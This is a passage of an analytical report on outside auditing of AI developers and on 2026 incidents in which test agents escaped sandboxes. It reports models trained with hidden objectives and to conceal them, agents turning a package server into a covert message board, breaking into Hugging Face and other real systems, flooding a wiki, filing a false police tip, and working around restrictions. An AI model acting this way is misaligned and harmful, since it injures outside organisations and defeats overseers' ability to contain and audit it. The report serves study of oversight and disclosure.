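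Every question also counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for explaining how it prevents theft of its model as for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies did.

Even published information may not reach the people who need it. For the six companies that submitted no report, the Stanford team also had an AI agent search for relevant documents. On an average of 13 questions per company, the agent found useful information that the human experts had missed, and on eight the experts found information that the agent had missed. Customers choosing a model usually have less time and expertise, so they would probably miss more.

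A study of what users do after a disclosure would be more informative than another comparison of scores. The GitHub tools that Guan attacked would suit such a study well because many public projects list the exact version of each tool they use. Researchers could count how many projects switched to a safer version in the month after a public advisory and compare that with the month after a quiet fix.

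## What outside investigators find with limited and with fuller access

Outsiders can't tell from a company's publications how much more they would find with better access. To measure the effect of access, researchers have planted a flaw in a model, given investigators different kinds of access, and counted how many found it. Two investigations in 2026 add evidence from real companies, where nobody knew in advance what there was to find.

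### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test questions and attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | Attacks guided by that information |
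| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | Use the whole model, including its weights | Study of its internal workings, and further training |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documents and internal test results | Checks on how the company built and tested the model |

A company can grant outside-the-box access without showing anyone the weights, or the other way round.

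By early 2024, most publicly known outside audits of the leading private models had been black-box. Casper and colleagues thought these audits missed too much. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Testers also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. This matters for security because a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to run the filter.

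An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether it has a dormant dangerous ability, and anyone who stole the model could do the same.

In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more modest case for black-box testing, as the minimum for an informative audit, because it works on any kind of model, captures how the system behaves in practice, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum can still be insufficient. The remaining disagreement is about how much more auditors find with fuller access, which experiments can help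 answer.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind at Anthropic as a game. They gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automatic judges that developers use in training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of these judges, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. Finally, they trained it not to admit what it was doing.

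Four teams tried to find the objective without being told what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only query the model and had no training data, and it did not find the objective.

The result fits what Casper and colleagues had argued, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a 1 in 4 chance that it was the restricted one. The restricted team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show how much each mattered.

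The training data was also unusually revealing because it contained documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. A company whose model had learned an unwanted behavior by accident would have no such documents to give investigators.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*, also with several researchers from Anthropic. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or example conversations that demonstrated it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced four versions of each behaviour.

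The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) while questioning the target, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, so each success rate below comes from 896 audits:

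| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three unusual ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that tried many prompts in one of those three ways | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

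The best tools were all black-box, and one of the white-box tools made the agent considerably worse. These results seem to weaken the argument that auditors need access to a model's internals.

Black-box access here includes three ways of prompting that customers don't get in an ordinary chat window. The auditor can make the model continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer the auditor has begun. A developer could offer these to vetted researchers without revealing its weights or training data, so a company worried about rivals could let outsiders find a good deal more while revealing little. The company would have reason not to offer them to everyone, since starting a model's answer can draw out responses the model would otherwise avoid.

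The gains also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The overall rate was 58% and the four groups of models are equal in size, so the agent must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Chat alone did almost as well on those models. Accidental flaws don't come from training a model on 40,000 documents that describe them, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to real models.

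The five white-box tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but they often made results worse on harder models. This was partly because the auditing agent underused the tools, mistook noise for evidence, or saw the right evidence and drew no conclusion from it. Three of the tools also covered only the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, so the agent couldn't use them to examine whatever had made it suspicious. A skilled person with the weights and the freedom to choose their own methods might do much better.

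None of AuditBench's 13 sets of tools included the training data, which all three successful teams in the auditing game had. AuditBench therefore provides evidence about access to a model's internals but little about outside-the-box access, such as access to training data.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gives more support to white-box access. Its researchers fine-tuned AuditBench models to bring out their hidden behaviours, which an auditor can do only with the weights or the developer's help. The method worked on all seven models they tried. However, they had first screened 13 models and kept those that displayed their behaviour in more than half of the responses meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. This removed the models with the faintest behaviours, which are presumably the hardest to audit. Seven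 successes out of seven are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

Auditors' knowledge can matter as much as their tools. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques detected nothing in small models at the three lowest levels of auditor knowledge.

In each of these tests, someone had planted one flaw and could check whether the investigators found it. An investigator at a real company doesn't know how many flaws there are, if any, and nobody can tell afterwards what the investigation missed.

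### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders study what the agents had done: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and describes their working conditions unusually frankly.

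OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them.

The agreement did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had handled the incident. It also excluded earlier and later events that OpenAI itself had described, including agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. An investigator limited to the agreed questions could explain what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped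 them sooner.

The original plan was a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. When the investigators asked how OpenAI had built this collection, it invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They then pointed out that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. Some overlapped with the earlier ones, so the total came to about 1,300.

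The extra data changed the findings. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of what had happened, and of what the agents were collectively trying to do, "shifted greatly" on the last visit. For example, the investigators had thought that a recurring label referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been organising much of the work.

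This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison from a real company, because the same people studied the same incident with less data and then with more. The comparison is imperfect because by August the investigators had also had more time, more conversations with staff and more computing capacity.

Sample size matters most for rare behaviour. If one transcript in 100 contains something important, a random sample of 30 would miss it 74% of the time, while a random sample of 285 would miss it 6% of the time. To save time, the investigators often scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts at first, even though they had 285. OpenAI's first selection also wasn't random. It consisted of transcripts with signs of the intrusion, so it probably revealed more about the break-in than about what led up to it.

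### What the investigators could check

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company, but it ruled out the most informative experiment, giving the model the same task again with one detail changed to see whether it still misbehaved.

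The investigators found a good way to test whether their data was complete. They had both the transcripts and a copy of the messages that agents had sent one another, so they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. METR concluded that agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. The collection captured only a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had gaps. An auditor can run this kind of check only with two sets of records that should match. The investigators' only evidence that nobody had edited the transcripts was OpenAI's word and the fact that they hadn't noticed any redaction.

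The three investigators had access to 1,300 transcripts but too little time to read them all. They had 18 working days between them, and many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens.

They therefore relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For an investigation of this size, computing capacity is also a form of access. The work used about $400,000 of computing at list prices, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the average transcript had three million tokens, the higher limit would have cut the time for one pass through the whole collection from about 100 minutes to 10.

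One drawback of using GPT-5.6 Sol as an assistant was that it had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. It also made ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

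Another company's model might have been less biased in the agents' favor. But OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system read its models' raw reasoning, which it was already reluctant to make public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of this reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some numbers and some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. According to METR, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

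Paraphrase is a minor limitation for establishing what an agent did but a larger one for judging what it intended, because readers then have to accept the investigators' interpretation of words they can't see.

### Who invites the investigators

METR admitted that the investigators had worried that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after later incidents, and that this worry had influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their substantive claims. They praised OpenAI as very forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

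The praise has some basis, since OpenAI twice offered more access than it had agreed to. But people hoping to be invited back would probably praise the company anyway, so the praise is weak evidence. The admission is more useful because it suggests that the report's counts and dates are more trustworthy than its choice of what to stress, since a company can negotiate wording more easily than numbers.

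In the newsletter Transformer, Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for letting outsiders in at all, but objected that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Cotra seems to agree with much of this. By their account, she wrote that nobody should have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

METR could have refused these terms, but then the public would probably have had only OpenAI's version. An evaluator in this position has little bargaining power because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and any of them can stop inviting it.

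METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that the fear of losing access may be somewhat exaggerated. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought Anthropic had inferred too much from a small, coarsely worded survey about the use of its models. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is only one case, but it is evidence that investigators don't always lose access when they criticize a company.

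### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had far more time than the investigation at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details of the arrangement:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One incident | Acceleration of research by AI |
| Dates in 2026 | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October |
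| Working time | 18 person-days | About 140 person-days |
| Conversations with staff | Nine researchers | About 15 interviews |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free use of models |
| Main redactions | Raw reasoning beyond 30 passages, some numbers, some details of the main model | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic allowed METR to look for longer, but the public saw less of what METR had seen.

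METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

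Readers can't tell from these figures alone whether 2 is a better estimate than 1.4, because METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions more of a problem. A competent evaluator's summary of clear evidence would have been nearly as good as the original, but here another expert might have arrived at 1.5 from the same material.

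Anthropic has since defended the redactions to the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, which asked about them in November 2026. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, repeated that the material could speed up other developers and declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee doesn't build AI models and can take evidence in private, so the stated reason justifies this refusal only if Anthropic feared that the material would leak.

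### A difference of 0.03

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, while the private version gave this estimate with less certainty. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

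The public statement was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But no one can measure the speed of research to within 0.03, and METR's later estimate had a confidence interval more than 40 times that wide. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would reasonably assume some margin remained, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

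Even the most careful outsider couldn't have learned from the public version alone how small the margin was. The correction depended on an evaluator who could compare the two versions and had permission to say publicly that they differed. The correction was also slow. METR published its review on 5 November, almost three months after it started work at Anthropic, when the models covered in the August report were nearly four months old.

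### Levels of assurance

The investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic each followed terms negotiated for that investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms, with four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

AAL-1 reflects the best current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of advanced models and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. The paper describes the two higher levels as not yet feasible. Auditors would make even fewer assumptions at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they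 could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The levels are useful because they separate how much material investigators receive from how much they must take on trust. The investigators at OpenAI had deep access, with over a million message entries and a great deal of raw reasoning. But OpenAI chose the dates, ran the searches that produced the transcripts, and vouched for their integrity. A company that wanted to mislead the investigators could have left something out, and the check with 100 messages would have caught this only if the messages were still there when the transcripts were missing.

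Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance documents and staff, with more access for higher levels of assurance. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse the material and give the auditors only a summary. The trouble GPT-5.6 Sol caused at OpenAI is a reason to be cautious about using an AI system this way, at least when the company being audited supplies it.

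Under the proposal, auditors would also set their own criteria instead of checking measures the company had picked, and would disclose their financial ties to the company. Companies could correct factual errors but not exert undue influence on the conclusions. Comments like OpenAI's on emphasis and tone would be hard to justify under that rule. The full report would go to the company's board and executives and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Each finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, which could be within weeks for a fast-changing model.

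Many of the contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already assess AI companies or might do so, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but someone without that interest should probably decide how much auditing is worth paying for. Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate body to oversee the auditors.

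Even a regulator with the full report would still depend on one auditor's interpretation. When the evidence is both secret and ambiguous, as it was at Anthropic, a company could show the same material to a second evaluator, who would record an estimate before seeing the first. Publishing both estimates would tell rivals almost nothing new. The public would have much better grounds for believing the figure if the estimates were 2.0 and 1.9, but would know not to rely on either if they were 2.0 and 1.3.

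## Incidents of 2026: who knew what, and when

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies broke into outsiders' systems or wrote to their websites without permission. Most of the people affected heard about it late, but for different reasons. A developer that stays silent may not have recognised what its agent did, or it may know and be either checking or withholding the information. To tell these apart, it helps to know when the event happened, when the developer recognised it, when the affected party heard, and when the public heard.

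### Forty-six days of signs at OpenAI

The intrusion at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents taking the test from the internet and from one another. The agents got out through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages, then entered Hugging Face using leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws.

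OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the first signs to the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were getting online without permission.

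On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. The agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

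The intrusion began 46 days after the first sighting, 14 days after the June alert and 6 days after the July one. Something different went wrong each time. In May, a team saw the problem, but word of it apparently didn't reach the people who later had to act. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. In June, the responders understood much of the problem but judged it tolerable. In July, they repaired the server and let the tests continue.

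OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published on the same day as the technical report, mentions the May sighting but leaves the June alert out of its chronology. Its readers would probably conclude that OpenAI had a communication problem, although the June decision was more a problem of judgement.

OpenAI did promptly tell one outsider, JFrog, which makes the software the agents had exploited. It reported the flaw on 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken over the server. Software companies have had a routine for reporting such flaws for decades. OpenAI had no comparable routine for reporting that its agents were breaking into systems and cooperating to do so.

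Nothing in either account suggests that anyone decided to hide the early signs. But both accounts are OpenAI's own, and METR's investigators had no mandate to examine how the company handled the incident.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had obtained any OpenAI data.

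OpenAI found out partly by luck that it was the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. By 19 July its agents had moved on to attacking OpenAI's own network, and unusual activity there set off an alert. If they had not attacked that network, the company might not have found out for some time. OpenAI says these attacks played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

On 20 July, staff following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

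Sharing evidence earlier might have helped here, though this time the victim, Hugging Face, had the useful fact. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by 16 July and passed it to OpenAI, OpenAI could have made the connection up to four days sooner. It would then probably have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. This is conjecture, because it's unclear when Hugging Face found the name or whether it recognised whose server it was.

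### What the first statement left out

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public one day later. In its statement of 21 July, which it described as preliminary, OpenAI (2026) named one of the models involved, explained that the agents had been taking a test, and said it had reported a flaw to the maker of the package software.

It didn't mention the signs of May, June and early July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing. In the last days of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack. OpenAI's update that day consisted of seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026).

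OpenAI's staff first spoke publicly about the message board, and its beginnings in May, at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, 36 days after its first statement, the company disclosed that employees had seen some of this as it happened.

OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July, so by 21 July it held a record of agents taking over the server. Its statement nevertheless called the test environment "highly isolated". This comes closer to withholding than anything before 20 July. OpenAI could fairly answer that it was still working out how the events were connected, but that explains a delay of one or two weeks better than one of five.

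Other developers who use ExploitGym were the most likely to benefit from a faster account. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Another developer could act on that immediately by removing tasks that may be impossible or by letting agents give up. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

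We can only guess whether publishing this in July would have prevented anything. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that even the August report omitted the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Companies can use ExploitGym's standard prompts or write their own, so other users of the test would want to know which OpenAI did.

### Would an earlier warning have protected Hugging Face?

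OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face by stopping the tests, without disclosing anything outside the company. If OpenAI had suspended ExploitGym on 27 June and kept it suspended, or had not resumed it on 7 July, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would almost certainly not have been running.

OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but monitoring that a company improves after an incident will naturally do well on that incident.

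The benefit of warning Hugging Face in advance is much less certain. On 26 May, agents found six leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion. Its report also does not say that the team that saw agents online in May knew the agents had been using Hugging Face.

If the team had known and had told Hugging Face, the site might have searched its public pages for other leaked tokens. In July the agents began with 14 such tokens from a public dataset on the site. But agents this persistent could well have found other tokens or another way in, so a warning might only have delayed them.

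Secrecy towards outsiders therefore explains little of what happened to Hugging Face. The knowledge that would have prevented the intrusion was already inside OpenAI.

### A search of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's statement probably did more good for organisations unconnected to Hugging Face. Two days after it appeared, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search was a response to OpenAI's disclosure.

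The search covered 141,006 test runs. On the first day of the search, 23 July, Anthropic found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live. In one incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get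 further in. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. Without the search, the victims would presumably have kept using credentials that had ended up in a test log.

Routine checks would probably have missed the break-ins, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs. Somebody who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 16,000 for a 50% chance. OpenAI's statement gave Anthropic a reason to search all the runs and something specific to search for.

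Naming the source of the attack also seems to have mattered. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but Anthropic says its search was prompted by OpenAI's statement five days later. A developer who reads that an unknown agent has attacked a website will probably think of criminals, but has reason to check its own tests once it learns that the agent escaped from a rival's.

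If OpenAI had published what its staff saw on 26 May, and Anthropic had responded with the same search, the victims could have changed their credentials eight weeks earlier. Publishing after 5 July would have given them about two extra weeks. Neither would have prevented the April break-ins. These gains are uncertain because Anthropic was reacting to a major attack on a well-known company, and a modest report about agents leaving each other notes might not have prompted anyone to search 141,006 test runs.

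### One fault, four companies

All three of Anthropic's incidents involved tests run with Irregular, a firm that builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Anthropic attributed the live internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, whose customers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, confirmed that a single fault led to the break-ins all four disclosed. Irregular says it notified the companies in late July. OpenAI's cases with Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. Constantin dates the incidents to May, although Anthropic dates its earliest to April.

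In Anthropic's case, OpenAI's statement clearly came before any notice from Irregular. Anthropic says that it told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and that neither company had known of the fault until Anthropic found it the week before.

If that is right, Irregular had nothing to tell Meta, Google or OpenAI before about 24 July, so OpenAI's public statement came before Irregular's notices to them as well. Meta and Google probably learned of their own incidents from Irregular, though they may also have begun searches after reading OpenAI's statement. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to find a fault at Irregular, a supplier the two companies shared, and Irregular then told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into other systems too. The dates fit this sequence, but the link between Anthropic's discovery and Irregular's notices is an inference.

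Private notice worked well once somebody had found the fault, with four rival companies all hearing about it within days. This is close to the best outcome in the hypothetical example of a faulty test set-up shared by several firms, where a private warning on the first day removed most of the risk. But in the real case, nobody knew about the fault for about the first three months.

The public found out much later. Anthropic published on 30 July, and Meta confirmed its incident in August. On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems, after knowing for about seven weeks.

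An earlier announcement from Google would probably not have prevented further break-ins through this fault, because every affected developer had heard of it privately and Anthropic had already described it in public. For Google's three victims, the most important date was when Google told them, which may have been long before September.

The slow publication distorted the evidence because, for weeks, readers could reasonably count four companies' incidents as four separate failures. If each test environment has a 10% chance of leaking in a given season, the chance of four independent leaks is 1 in 10,000, while the chance of one leak that affects four companies is 1 in 10. Readers who assumed four independent leaks would have thought that containment was failing everywhere at once.

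A shared fault explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did when they realised they were online. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped. Constantin is therefore only partly right to argue that the fault makes the incidents a matter of managing suppliers rather than of what models can do.

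Removing accidental internet access doesn't help when testers provide access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had given it internet access.

### A health portal, a wiki and a police tip

Some of those affected waited much longer than Hugging Face to find out. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in November 2026 in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

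How much of those three months counts as withholding depends on when OpenAI recognised the breach. Either way, the Australian government couldn't check what the agent had seen and had no particular reason to look for the weakness that had let the agent in, which a criminal could also have used. Earlier notice would have shortened the exposure, but it is unclear whether it would have prevented a second break-in, since there may never have been one.

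OpenAI's agents also filled DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. They published their findings on 4 September.

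OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and acknowledged not having disclosed it. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information.

If Reuters is right, this is the clearest case of withholding among these incidents. OpenAI's leaders probably already knew about the wiki on 26 August, when the company published its technical report on Hugging Face. That report uses a hypothetical message to illustrate agents improvising ways to communicate, although the company apparently had a real example with thousands of messages.

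Anyone who opened the wiki's edit history could have seen the posts, but outsiders did not know which company's agents had written them. If OpenAI had disclosed that the agents were its own, the owners of other neglected websites could have blocked edits by strangers, and other developers could have checked whether their agents were doing the same thing. No one knows how many would have done so. The posts seem to have harmed the wiki mostly by cluttering it.

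In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, in a wider report on unintended actions by its models, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of the cases it covered, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*

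This tip did no known harm because it was marked as spam, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police had good reason to object to the delay, since retracting such a tip the same day would have prevented nearly all of that harm, and retracting it two months later would have prevented very little.

### The delays side by side

For Meta, Google and OpenAI's tests with Irregular, the table counts recognition from Irregular's notice in late July.

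| Case | Event | From event to recognition | From recognition to telling the affected party | From recognition to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 3–4 months for the earliest | 3 days (two of the three) | 6 days |
| Meta: an outside service | May | 2–3 months | Unclear | Up to 5 weeks |
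| OpenAI: tests with Irregular | May | 2–3 months | Unclear | Up to 5 weeks |
| Google: three companies | May | 2–3 months | Unclear | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | Unclear | Unclear (about 3 months after the event) | Unclear |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Several weeks, according to Reuters |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | July | About 2 months, including the time to report it | Included in the 2 months | Public on 9 October |

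Where the dates are precise enough to show when the developer recognised the event, most of the delay in disclosure came before that point. Even Google was unaware of its break-ins for longer than it kept quiet about them. Better monitoring would have saved the victims more time than faster announcements.

The unclear entries could change these findings. A company that told a victim promptly has more reason to publish the date than one that waited, so the cases with complete dates were probably handled better than the rest.

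### OpenAI sets itself deadlines

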